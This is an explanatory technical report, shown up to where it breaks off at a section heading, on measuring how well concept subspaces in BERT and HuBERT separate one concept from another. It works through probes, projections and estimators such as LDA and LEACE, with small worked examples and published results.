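# Purity and interference: testing whether a concept subspace is disentangled from other concepts in language and speech models

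## Concept subspaces, probes and projections

Purity and interference measure how well a neural network separates one human-interpretable concept from another in its internal representations. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) defined both in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* and applied them to a language model and a speech model. They start from a small set of directions that represents one concept, such as a person's profession. Purity measures how little those directions reveal about another concept, such as gender, and interference measures how hard gender becomes to read once the directions are removed. Two companion measures, retention and leakage, capture how much of the profession information lies inside and outside the directions, respectively.

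### Activations, BERT and HuBERT

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers for each piece of the input. This list is called an activation vector, and it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. The ambient space is the whole of that space at the layer a researcher chooses.

BERT is a masked language model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it by choosing 15% of the word pieces in a text, masking most of them, and having the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. It does not write text from left to right as a chatbot does, so tests that score a model's written answers do not apply to it. The smaller version has 110 million parameters, 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation vector. Every input begins with a special marker, whose vector researchers often use as a summary of the whole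 text. BERT is now a small and old model, but much of the work on concept subspaces uses it.

HuBERT does something similar for sound. It is self-supervised, so it learns from audio without transcripts. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) created training labels by using a clustering algorithm to sort short stretches of audio into 100 groups by acoustic similarity. They then masked some stretches and trained the network to predict the group of each one. Next, they clustered the network's own activations into 500 groups and trained again. The base model learned from 960 hours of recorded audiobooks. It too has 12 layers of 768 dimensions, and it outputs one vector for each 20-millisecond stretch of audio, called a frame.

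A phone is a single speech sound, such as the vowel in "cat" or the "s" in "sun". Naowarat and colleagues labelled each HuBERT frame with its speaker and one of 39 phone classes.

### Concepts, subspaces and probes

In this line of work, a concept is a variable whose possible values can be written down as labels. In the biographies that Naowarat and colleagues ran through BERT, gender has two values and profession has 28. A concept subspace is the span of a few directions y₁, …, y_K in the ambient space, meaning all the points that can be reached by adding multiples of those directions. One direction spans a line through the origin, and two independent directions span a plane.

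Under this definition, any small set of directions, even random ones, would count as "the profession subspace" if someone called them that. Tests are therefore needed to determine whether a concept subspace is a good one.

The tests use probes, which are classifiers that predict a concept from activation vectors while the model stays fixed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant for each possible value of the concept, then picks the value with the highest total. A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. Always guessing the most common profession in the biographies is right 30.0% of the time, so a profession probe with 35% accuracy has found very little. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the reasons for keeping probes simple. Non-linear probes tended to do nearly as well on random labels, which a probe can only memorise, as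 on the true labels. Linear probes tended to show a larger gap, so their accuracy depends more on the activations and less on the probe. Belinkov also stresses that a successful probe establishes only a correlation between the vector and the label, and the model may not use that information.

### Projecting onto a subspace, and out of it

To run a probe inside a subspace, researchers first use a projection to extract the part of each activation that lies there. A projection is a matrix P that has the same effect whether applied once or twice (P² = P). For an activation x, Px is the part inside the subspace, and (I − P)x, where I is the identity matrix, is the remainder, which this literature calls the complement. To erase a concept, researchers keep the complement and discard Px.

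For an orthogonal projection, the part that P removes is always perpendicular to the subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then P = UUᵀ. For an oblique projection, the removed part is not always perpendicular to the subspace. The choice of projection can determine what a probe finds.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, gives a two-dimensional example. The concept is either +1 or −1, and so is the first coordinate, x₁, which is unrelated to the concept. The second coordinate is the sum of x₁ and the concept's value. The concept subspace is the vertical axis in both halves of the table, and only the angle of projection differs.

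| Activation (x₁, x₂) | Concept | Orthogonal: Px | Orthogonal: remainder | Oblique: Px | Oblique: remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (0, −2) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Both projections erase the concept completely, since each remainder depends only on x₁. The oblique projection makes a smaller edit, with an average squared distance of 1 between an activation and its remainder, compared with 2 for the orthogonal projection.

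Under the oblique projection, the part inside the subspace equals the concept exactly, so a probe for the concept scores 100% and a probe for x₁ can do no better than chance. Under the orthogonal projection, that part is still a sum of the concept and x₁, and a linear probe for either gets three of the four points right. If x₁ were gender, the same line would count as clean or contaminated depending on which projection is used.

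### Why anyone wants a separate subspace

One reason to delete a concept from a model's activations is to find out whether the model relies on it. If the model's predictions get worse, it was presumably using the concept, provided the deletion removed nothing else. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model, and its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A cruder method aimed at the same information raised the loss to 3.24. Someone who had used only the cruder method would have attributed the extra increase to the model's reliance on parts of speech.

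Fairness is another reason to test whether a concept subspace is disentangled. An employer's software that sorts biographies by profession should not rely on gender, and one remedy is to remove the gender subspace from the vectors before classifying them. This is worth doing only if the profession information remains.

Speech researchers usually want to ignore who is talking. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) averaged the frames of each of 40 speakers and found the main directions v along which those averages differ. They then removed each direction from every frame using the orthogonal projection z′ = z − (zᵀv)v. In the largest of their three models, this raised a speaker probe's error from 0.45% to 82.30%, while a phone probe's error barely changed, from 25.18% to 25.37%. *Self-Supervised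 Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) hypothesizes a finer division, in which a single frame holds the previous, current and next phones in mutually orthogonal subspaces. This would let a model tell the order of sounds.

Finally, researchers use steering to change a model's output by adding a direction to its activations as it runs. They generally want to change one property, such as sentiment, and leave the rest of the behaviour alone, but a direction that represents two concepts will change both.

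### Why an accurate probe is not enough

A probe can predict profession accurately from a subspace that also encodes other concepts, such as gender. Naowarat and colleagues averaged BERT's vectors for each of the 28 professions and took the span of the averages. Inside that subspace, a profession probe was 72.2% accurate, close to the 74.7% it reached in the full ambient space. But a gender probe inside the same subspace was 99.2% accurate, while always guessing the more common gender would have been 53.5% accurate.

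The angle of the projection is part of the problem. Projecting obliquely onto nearly the same directions, using the LEACE method, raised gender error inside the subspace to 26.6%, which is a large improvement but still well below 46.5%.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for one concept can also use another, even when the representation has features that encode only the first. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, profession first and gender second, with two women at (1, 1) and (−1, 3) and two men at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The gender coordinate alone separates the women from the men, with a gap of 1 between the boundary and the nearest person. A boundary tilted by 45 degrees also separates them, with a gap of about 1.41. Common training objectives favour the wider gap, so the probe learns the tilted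 direction, which weights profession and gender equally. Kumar and colleagues show that such a tilt appears whenever profession lines up with gender among the people nearest the gender-only boundary.

The probe's accuracy is 100% either way, so accuracy doesn't reveal the damage, but erasure does. Projecting out the tilted direction moves both the woman at (1, 1) and the man at (−1, −1) to (0, 0), although their professions were opposite. The other two move to (−2, 2) and (2, −2), where their genders are as easy to tell apart as before. The edit has destroyed profession information and left gender information behind.

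### The linearity assumption

The discussion so far assumes that a concept lies in a flat subspace and that a weighted sum can read it. Interpretability researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. Some recurrent networks store a word's position in concentric shells, and language models place the days of the week on a circle and the numbers they add together on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also argues that the strong version is almost certainly false for Transformer language models, the family that includes today's chatbots, but accepts that directions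 approximate many features well.

If the seven days of the week are represented as points on a circle, they fit in a plane, and a linear probe with one weighted sum per day can tell them apart. A two-dimensional subspace would therefore work where a single direction fails. Concentric shells are harder for a linear probe, because no flat boundary separates an inner shell from an outer one. Naowarat and colleagues say their framework would allow non-linear probes, but they use only linear ones in their experiments.

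A probe's accuracy also depends on how the labels are defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small network that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the pieces were relabelled as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A poor score may therefore mean that the researcher probed for the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity makes sense only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

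### From disentanglement to erasure

The idea that a good representation keeps separate things separate predates its use on language models, but for a long time it had no agreed definition. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) proposed one in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. On their definition, a representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces and each kind of change affects only one of them. For example, an object on a grid can move sideways, move up and down, or change colour, and each change leaves the other properties alone, so each should have its own subspace. The definition does not fix how many dimensions a subspace has or which axes it uses, so colour could take up one dimension (hue) or three (red, green, blue). Some changes cannot be given separate subspaces. Rotations of a solid object about three axes give different results in different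 orders, so they have to share one. The definition is hard to apply directly to text, because nobody knows how to change the gender of a biography's subject and be sure that nothing else has changed. Naowarat and colleagues therefore recast it in terms of linear erasure, where the ideal subspace represents only one concept and deleting it does not damage the representation of any other.

Many earlier disentanglement scores require a list of the true factors that generated the data and treat one dimension per factor as ideal. Both conditions can hold for images that a program draws from known settings of position, size and colour. A real biography has no such list, and "profession" is a label people find useful, not necessarily a factor that generated the text. There is also no reason to expect 28 professions, or the voices of 40 speakers, to lie along a single axis. A score that assumes one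 dimension per factor would penalize a profession subspace for having more than one dimension, even if the subspace contained no information about gender.

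## What purity and interference measure

Naowarat and colleagues judge a subspace only through probes, so a concept's subspace can have any number of dimensions rather than exactly one. To test a profession subspace against gender, a researcher needs a projection P onto the subspace and activations x labelled with both profession and gender. The researcher then trains four probes, two to predict profession (the target concept Y) and two to predict gender (the other concept Y′). In each pair, one probe gets only the part of the activation inside the subspace, Px, and the other gets only the part outside it, (I − P)x.

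### The four scores and their bounds

Let acc(Y; Px) be the share of test examples for which a probe trained on Px predicts Y correctly, and let err = 1 − acc be the share it gets wrong. The scores are then:

- retention = acc(Y; Px)
- leakage = acc(Y; (I − P)x)
- purity = err(Y′; Px)
- interference = err(Y′; (I − P)x)

The subspace contains its own concept if retention is high and leakage is low, and it is disentangled from the other concept if purity is high and interference is low.

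Purity and interference are both error rates for the other concept, such as gender when the subspace is meant to capture profession. Purity is the gender error inside the profession subspace, where gender should be missing, so higher is better. Interference is the gender error in the complement, where gender should survive, so lower is better. An error of 45% is therefore very good for purity and very bad for interference. The word "purity" makes it easy to forget that a high error is the good result.

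Each score ranges between a probe's performance on the ambient space and the majority baseline. The last two columns give the values for a profession subspace in BERT, tested against gender.

| Score | Best case | Worst case | Best in BERT | Worst in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Ambient accuracy for Y | Majority accuracy for Y | 74.7% | 30.0% |
| Leakage | Majority accuracy for Y | Ambient accuracy for Y | 30.0% | 74.7% |
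| Purity | Majority error for Y′ | Ambient error for Y′ | 46.5% | 0.9% |
| Interference | Ambient error for Y′ | Majority error for Y′ | 0.9% | 46.5% |

Probe accuracy in the ambient space is an upper limit because any prediction a linear probe can make from the subspace is also possible from the full activation. A probe on Px computes weighted sums wᵀPx, and each equals (Pᵀw)ᵀx, a weighted sum of the original activation. The same holds for the complement. The majority baseline is the lower limit because a probe with zero weights can still predict the most common class using its constants.

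These limits apply to the best possible probe. Real probes learn from a finite sample and sometimes score just outside them. Naowarat and colleagues found that some profession probes in BERT did slightly better inside the subspace than on the full activation, and they attribute this to probes generalizing better from fewer dimensions.

### Guardedness and collateral damage

The literature on concept erasure calls leakage "guardedness" and interference "collateral damage".

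The first two terms are opposites, since guardedness is the absence of leakage. In *LEACE*, activations guard a concept if no classifier of a given type can use them to predict it with a lower loss than a constant guess. *LEACE* includes a proof that, for linear classifiers, this holds exactly when every class has the same average activation. If nurses, surgeons and every other profession have the same average vector in the complement, no linear probe can do better there than a constant guess on the usual training losses.

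Guardedness is also all-or-nothing, so it doesn't measure how much a concept leaks. This matters in practice because an eraser estimates the class averages from a sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) cautions that guardedness on that sample doesn't guarantee guardedness on unseen data, and that a non-linear classifier may recover the concept even where linear guardedness holds.

"Collateral damage" is a looser term for any harm that erasure does to useful information other than the target. A probe can measure some of it. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's biography vectors and refitted a profession classifier, whose accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.1%. This gives an interference score of 21.9%, compared with a best case of 20.7%.

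Erasure studies do not usually report retention or purity. Someone who erases gender discards the gender subspace and needs only the complement to be intact. What else the subspace contains matters when someone wants to keep it. For example, an engineer who plans to recognise speech from a phone subspace hopes that it contains no information about the speaker.

### Placing a score between its bounds

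A raw purity score means little without its bounds. A purity of 25.3% is middling when the other concept is gender. When the other concept is profession, it is the worst possible score, because a profession probe on BERT's full activations makes exactly that many errors. A simple rescaling puts the two cases on one scale:

rescaled error = (error − ambient error) / (majority error − ambient error)

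A value of 0 means that a probe predicts the other concept as well as it does from the full activation, and a value of 1 means that it does no better than the majority baseline. Purity should be close to 1 and interference close to 0. This report adds the rescaling as an aid; Naowarat and colleagues give raw percentages next to their bounds. For the profession subspace that LEACE finds in BERT, gender error is 26.6%, so the rescaled purity is (26.6 − 0.9) / (46.5 − 0.9), or 0.56.

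*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes something similar for probe scores in general, with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that simple features of the input can already achieve, which makes it stricter than the majority baseline. For the Othello network from the previous section, always guessing the most common state of a square is right 46% of the time, and a linear probe for black, white or empty squares reaches 74%. But a classifier that uses only which player placed each disc, and ignores later flips, reaches 80%. The probe's score is therefore no evidence that the network tracks the flips.

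The majority baseline is a better reference for purity because purity measures whether gender can be read from the subspace at all. A hiring tool can be biased by gender information whether it came from a pronoun or a subtle inference. Garg, by contrast, wants to know whether a model has computed something beyond what its input reveals.

Garg's cautions also apply here. A rescaled score is unstable when the gap between the bounds is small. For example, if the ambient error is 40% and the majority error is 46%, one extra percentage point of error moves the score by 0.17. Both bounds are also estimates, so a mistake in either distorts the score, and noise in the estimates can push it slightly below 0 or above 1.

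### Why neither score implies the other

Deleting the profession subspace can make gender harder to read from what remains, even if gender is unreadable inside the subspace. Deletion can also leave gender intact when gender is readable inside the subspace. Two small constructions show why. In both, Y and Y′ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the majority baseline is 50%.

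Suppose first that a model stores the other concept, Y′, twice, so that its activations are (Y, Y′, Y′), and that the subspace for Y is the first two coordinates. A probe inside the subspace reads Y′ from the second coordinate without error, so purity is at its worst, 0%. A probe on the complement also reads Y′ without error, from the second copy, so interference is at its best, 0%. Containment is perfect too, because Y is fully readable inside the subspace and absent outside it. Someone who measured only leakage and interference, as in an erasure study, would miss the impurity.

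A subspace can be pure and still interfere. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, x₁ = Y′ + N and x₂ = N, where N is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and Y is the sign of N. The subspace for Y is the x₂ axis, which predicts Y perfectly. It contains no information about Y′, because N is independent of Y′, so purity is at its best value, 50%.

In the full space, Y′ = x₁ − x₂, so a linear probe can predict Y′ without error. An orthogonal projection that deletes x₂ leaves only x₁, in which the noise can outweigh the signal. For example, an activation with Y′ = +1 and N = −2 is the point (−1, −2). With both coordinates, the probe computes −1 − (−2) = 1, which is right. With only x₁ = −1, it predicts −1, which is wrong. The best threshold on x₁ is 0, and the probe fails whenever the noise has the opposite sign to Y′ and is larger in magnitude. The probability of this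 is the same as that of a Gaussian variable being more than a third of a standard deviation above its mean, or about 37%. Deleting x₂ therefore raises the error for Y′ from 0% to 37%, even though x₂ alone contains no information about Y′.

x₂ is what statisticians call a suppressor, a variable that improves a prediction without being predictive itself. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, yet normal blood pressure rises with age. Age alone doesn't predict the disease, but a model needs it because whether a blood pressure reading is high depends on the patient's age. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses almost the same two coordinates as the construction above. One is a signal plus a disturbance, the other is the disturbance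 alone, and the same subtraction recovers the signal.

The interference here comes from the choice of subspace. The activation (Y′ + N, N) can be written as Y′ · (1, 0) + N · (1, 1). An oblique projection onto the direction (1, 1) can keep all of the second term and remove all of the first. The projected part then determines Y perfectly and contains no information about Y′, while the complement is exactly Y′. LEACE's formula yields this projection for these activations.

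| Activations | Subspace for Y | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Y, Y′, Y′) | First two coordinates | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| (Y′ + N, N) | x₂ axis, orthogonal projection | 100% | about 87% | 50% | about 37% |
| (Y′ + N, N) | Direction (1, 1), oblique projection | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The differences between these cases have names in information theory. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (Tokui and Sato, 2021) divides what two parts of a representation reveal about a concept into redundant information, which is present in both parts, unique information, which is in only one, and complementary information, which appears only when the parts are combined.

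If the two parts are a concept subspace and its complement, the division shows exactly how impurity and interference overlap. The subspace contains the redundant information about gender and the information unique to the subspace. Deleting the subspace destroys the unique information and the complementary information. Unique information therefore harms both scores, while a second copy of gender harms only purity and a noise-cancelling coordinate harms only interference. Error rates from linear probes follow these quantities only loosely, but the same pattern explains both constructions.

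### Why the direction of the test matters

A profession subspace can score poorly when tested against gender even if the gender subspace scores well when tested against profession, because the two tests examine different subspaces. The number of classes in each concept affects the size of its subspace.

Gender has two labelled values in the biographies, so its subspace is a line, and projecting an activation onto it leaves one number. That number is unlikely to separate 28 professions, which makes the gender subspace look pure. Deleting one dimension out of 768 is also unlikely to remove much information about profession, which keeps interference low. The profession subspace can have up to 28 dimensions, so it is much more likely to contain a direction that also separates women from men.

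In Naowarat and colleagues' BERT experiments, the gender and profession subspaces that LEACE found overlapped, but the overlap showed only in the profession subspace's scores. To claim that two concepts are disentangled from each other, one therefore needs to test each concept's subspace against the other concept.

### Why low retention makes the other scores empty

A subspace that represents nothing scores as perfectly disentangled. If P is the zero matrix, Px is the same for every biography, so the gender probe can only predict the majority class and purity is at its best. The complement is the whole activation, so interference is at its best too. Retention, however, falls to the majority baseline, which shows that the subspace doesn't represent the concept. Conversely, a subspace that covers the whole ambient space has perfect retention and leakage but the worst possible purity and interference.

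Real subspaces can come close to the first extreme. Naowarat and colleagues drew random directions in BERT's activation space and scored each as if it were the gender subspace. On average over five draws, purity was 70.0% and interference was 25.3%, both equal to the best case. The random directions were disentangled from profession because they represented hardly anything. Their retention was 60.3%, a little above the 53.5% baseline and far below the 99.1% a gender probe reaches on the full activation.

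A weak model causes similar problems. If a probe can barely predict profession from the full activation, no subspace can retain much of it, so low leakage does not show that a subspace is good. If a probe can barely predict gender from the full activation, the best and worst cases of purity and interference almost coincide, so the scores cannot distinguish a good subspace from a bad one. It therefore makes sense to check the ambient accuracy for both concepts first, then retention, then purity and interference.

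### Limits of the framework, and proposed extensions

Naowarat and colleagues warn against comparing raw scores across models, because the bounds depend on how well each model represents the concepts. For example, an interference score of 25% would mean no damage in a model whose ambient error is 25%, but considerable damage in one whose ambient error is 10%.

Comparisons across tasks are also difficult. Two-way classification is easier than 28-way classification, and majority baselines only partly correct for that. Rescaling has the same weakness, so results with the same rescaled error are not equally good across tasks. In BERT, a rescaled error of 0.5 corresponds to a raw error of 23.7% for gender and 47.7% for profession, so the probe still picks the right profession out of 28 more than half the time.

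The definitions also assume discrete labels, which suits professions and phones but not the pitch or energy of a voice. Naowarat and colleagues suggest replacing the classifiers with regression models for such concepts. A constant prediction of the average pitch would then replace the majority baseline, and squared error could replace the error rate. The rescaled error becomes 1 − R²(subspace)/R²(ambient), where R² is the share of the variance in pitch that the regression explains. According to *LEACE*, its erasure formula also works for continuous labels if the probe is an ordinary least-squares regression.

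A more serious restriction is that the framework tests one pair of concepts at a time. A profession subspace that is free of gender may still encode age or nationality. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue for testing several concepts together, and label each of their sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Naowarat and colleagues propose aggregating purity and interference over many other concepts, but do not say how. A plain average can hide a failure, because a subspace with a rescaled purity of 1 against nine concepts and 0 against the tenth would still average 0.9.

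Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) had already built an aggregate score, also called purity, in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*. They train classifiers to predict each concept from the representation of every other concept and put the results in a square table. They make a second table by predicting each concept from the true labels of every other concept. Their impurity score is the overall difference between the two tables, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score is more lenient than Naowarat and colleagues' measure when the labels themselves are correlated. If most nurses in a dataset are women, a flawless profession representation will predict gender to some extent. Naowarat and colleagues' measure counts this as an impurity because its best case is the majority error, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' score does not.

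Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues define a second score for information spread over several representations. For each concept, they set aside the representations that correlate with it and train one classifier to predict the concept from all the rest. A high score means that the remaining representations together predict the concept, even if none of them does so alone.

Even a complete set of pairwise tests can miss an interaction between concepts. Suppose A and B are independent concepts with values +1 and −1, and a subspace contains a single coordinate equal to A × B. Probes for A and B do no better than chance on this coordinate, so purity is perfect against both concepts. Yet the coordinate shows without error whether A and B match. A researcher who suspects such a combination can label it as a separate concept and test the subspace against it.

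## Choosing how to estimate and remove the subspace

To test a profession subspace, a researcher must first turn labelled activations into a projection P. Naowarat and colleagues compare five ways of doing this, which they call estimators, and add a random baseline. The choice of estimator greatly affects the scores.

### Five estimators and a baseline

Multinomial logistic regression (MLR) is an ordinary linear probe. It makes the probability of class k proportional to exp(w_kᵀx + b_k), and training finds the weight vectors w_k and constants b_k that best fit the labels. The concept subspace is the span of the weight vectors.

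Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds directions along which the classes are far apart relative to the spread within each class. Let S be the covariance matrix of the activations, which measures how each pair of activation entries varies together. It splits into S = S_w + S_b, where S_w is the covariance of activations around their own class average and S_b is the covariance of the class averages, weighted by class size. The LDA subspace is the span of the eigenvectors of S_w⁻¹S_b with nonzero eigenvalues.

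Class-centroid PCA (CPCA) is the speech researchers' method for finding speaker directions. Its subspace is the span of the class averages μ_k.

The covariance estimator (COV) is similar to CPCA. If each label is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the correct class, the covariance between the activations and position k of the label is p_k(μ_k − μ), where p_k is the share of examples in class k and μ is the overall average. COV takes the span of these vectors. CPCA does not subtract μ, so its subspace also contains the direction of the overall average and can have one extra dimension. For gender, COV gives a line and CPCA generally gives a plane. Removing the extra dimension does some harm in BERT. Deleting the line raises profession error from a best case of 25.3% to 26.5%, and deleting the plane raises it to 30.5%.

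All four estimators project orthogonally onto their subspace. LEACE also starts from C, but it allows for correlations between the entries of an activation. It uses a whitening matrix W = S^(−1/2), which transforms the activations so that they have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of WC, then

P = W⁻¹UUᵀW

Read from right to left, the formula for P whitens the activation, projects it orthogonally onto the whitened concept directions, and undoes the whitening, so P is generally an oblique projection in the original space. To erase the concept, a researcher replaces the activation x with x − P(x − μ), where x − μ is the centred activation.

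The random baseline (RAND) is the subspace spanned by random Gaussian vectors, one per class. It shows how well an arbitrary subspace of that size would do. In BERT, a random subspace with one vector per profession retains 53.4% accuracy on profession, far above the majority baseline of 30.0%, so a retention of 55% would not be evidence that an estimator had found the profession subspace.

### What LEACE guarantees

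*LEACE* proves that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because they give a linear probe the same average output for every class. If the loss is convex, as the usual training losses are, Jensen's inequality implies that the probe cannot have a lower expected loss than one that always outputs that average. Replacing each activation x with Mx, for some matrix M, changes the covariance between activations and labels from C to MC, so the edit guards the concept exactly when MC = 0.

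Many matrices satisfy MC = 0. LEACE uses the one that moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance. The same matrix is still the best choice if the distance weights some coordinates more than others.

The guarantee holds for the data from which the researcher computed C and S. A linear probe trained to its optimum on that data must output a constant, so its failure there is not evidence of erasure on other data. On new data, the class averages differ slightly from the estimates, so some signal remains after erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calculates how much remains when the original signal is strong relative to the estimation error. In whitened coordinates, the remaining squared distance between two class averages is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples, and it does not increase with the strength of the concept. When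 Naowarat and colleagues tested LEACE on unseen biographies, gender leakage was 58.6%, compared with a majority baseline of 53.5%.

### Directions read and directions removed

Any projection onto a K-dimensional subspace can be written as P = ABᵀ, where A and B each have K columns and BᵀA = I. This form makes the estimators easier to compare. Applying P to a vector x means computing the K numbers Bᵀx and using them as coefficients for the columns of A. The columns of B are the directions along which x is measured, and the columns of A are the directions removed when Px is subtracted from x. The columns of A and B span the same subspace in an orthogonal projection, but not in an oblique one.

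Retention and purity depend only on the directions read, which are the columns of B. A probe inside the subspace receives A(Bᵀx), and because the columns of A are independent, a linear probe can recover the K numbers in Bᵀx. Any other A with independent columns would give the probe the same information.

Leakage and interference depend only on the directions removed. A probe on the complement with weights w computes

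wᵀ(I − ABᵀ)x = vᵀx, where v = w − BAᵀw

Multiplying v by Aᵀ gives Aᵀw − AᵀBAᵀw, which is zero because AᵀB = I. The probe can therefore use only weight vectors perpendicular to the removed directions, the columns of A. It can use all such vectors, since v = w whenever w is already perpendicular to those columns, so the choice of B doesn't affect which predictions the probe can make.

For LEACE, A = W⁻¹U and B = WU. Since U spans the columns of WC, A spans the columns of C and B spans the columns of W²C = S⁻¹C. LEACE therefore removes the same directions as COV.

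It reads the same directions as LDA. The columns of S_b and C have the same span, so LDA's subspace is the span of S_w⁻¹C. This is also the span of S⁻¹C. If v is in the span of S⁻¹C, then Sv is in the span of C. So is S_b v, and therefore so is their difference, Sv − S_b v = S_w v. This means v is in the span of S_w⁻¹C, so LDA's subspace contains the span of S⁻¹C. The two have the same number of dimensions, so they are identical.

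| Estimator | Directions read | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| MLR | Probe weights | Probe weights |
| LDA | S⁻¹C | S⁻¹C |
| CPCA | C and the overall average | C and the overall average |
| COV | C | C |
| LEACE | S⁻¹C | C |

This derivation assumes that S has full rank and that the probes are linear and unregularised. Under these assumptions, LEACE should match LDA on retention and purity, and COV on leakage and interference. Regularisation penalises large weights, so the scale and arrangement of the inputs affect a regularised probe.

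Naowarat and colleagues' results agree closely with this derivation. For the profession subspace in BERT, LDA and LEACE both have a purity of 26.6%, while COV and LEACE have interference of 15.2% and 15.1%. Scores that the derivation doesn't require to match do differ, with leakage of 63.0% for LDA against 30.0% for LEACE, and a purity of only 0.8% for COV. Across the tests on BERT, a fine-tuned BERT and HuBERT, 22 of the 24 pairs of scores that should match do so to within 0.3 percentage points. The other two pairs, with gaps of 0.7 and 1.2 points, come from the fine-tuned BERT. Fine-tuning may have brought its covariance matrix closer to losing rank, and so closer to violating the first assumption.

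The derivation also shows that linearly erasing profession from these activations causes at least 15.1% interference, which is the amount LEACE causes. Any linear edit that guards profession must remove all the directions in C. After that, the best linear probe for gender is the same regardless of what the projection reads, and removing more directions cannot improve it. Lower interference therefore requires accepting some leakage. LDA, for example, has only 0.8% interference but leaves most of the profession information in the complement.

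### The estimators on four points

In the earlier four-point example, the orthogonal projection is COV's and the oblique projection is LEACE's. The activations are (x₁, x₂) with x₂ = x₁ + z, where z is the target concept and x₁ is the other concept.

The concept has no covariance with x₁ and a covariance of 1 with x₂, so C is the direction (0, 1). The covariance matrix S has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and S⁻¹C is (−1, 1). COV therefore reads x₂, a mixture of the two concepts. LDA and LEACE read x₂ − x₁, which is exactly z. (The within-class covariance S_w has no inverse here, so the LDA calculation has to use S instead.)

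| Estimator | Reads | Removes | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | x₂ − x₁ | (−1, 1) | 100% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| COV | x₂ | (0, 1) | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| LEACE | x₂ − x₁ | (0, 1) | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

COV's errors come from the two points where x₁ and z have opposite signs. Both have x₂ = 0, so a probe makes the same prediction for both and gets one wrong, whether it is predicting z or x₁.

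LDA's weakness is leakage. After it removes the direction (−1, 1), the remaining coordinate is x₁ + x₂ = 2x₁ + z, which takes the values 3, 1, −1 and −3 when z is +1, −1, +1 and −1 respectively. A threshold between 1 and 3 classifies three of the four points correctly, which gives the 75% in the table. A fitted logistic probe would miss this remaining signal because symmetry puts its threshold at 0, where it classifies only two points correctly and the measured leakage is 50%.

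All three estimators have perfect interference on these points, but not on all data. In the earlier construction with activations (Y′ + N, N), where Y is the sign of the noise N, C points along (1, 1) and S⁻¹C points along (0, 1). LDA therefore removes (0, 1) with the same orthogonal projection that raised the error for Y′ to 37%, while COV and LEACE remove (1, 1) and leave Y′ intact.

### Older erasers

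Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from 2020, trains a linear probe to predict the concept, projects out the direction of the probe's weights, and repeats this on what is left until a probe can no longer predict the concept. On the four points, the first round would remove (−1, 1), as LDA does. A second round would remove the only remaining dimension, and x₁ with it.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in BERT. In the *LEACE* experiments, 20 rounds of INLP on 18 part-of-speech tags deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the tags better than the majority baseline. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) object that INLP also makes random changes to the activations. These changes make it harder to attribute a drop in performance to the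 loss of one concept. The simpler of their two replacements, mean projection, removes the difference between two class averages and is the same as COV for a concept with two values.

RLACE, from 2022, searches directly for a small subspace to delete. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and a limited-rank linear transformation optimized to prevent this. In the *LEACE* experiments, RLACE erased gender from BERT's representations almost perfectly, but it took about 100 times as long as LEACE, which needs no search.

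### Why the size of the edit still matters

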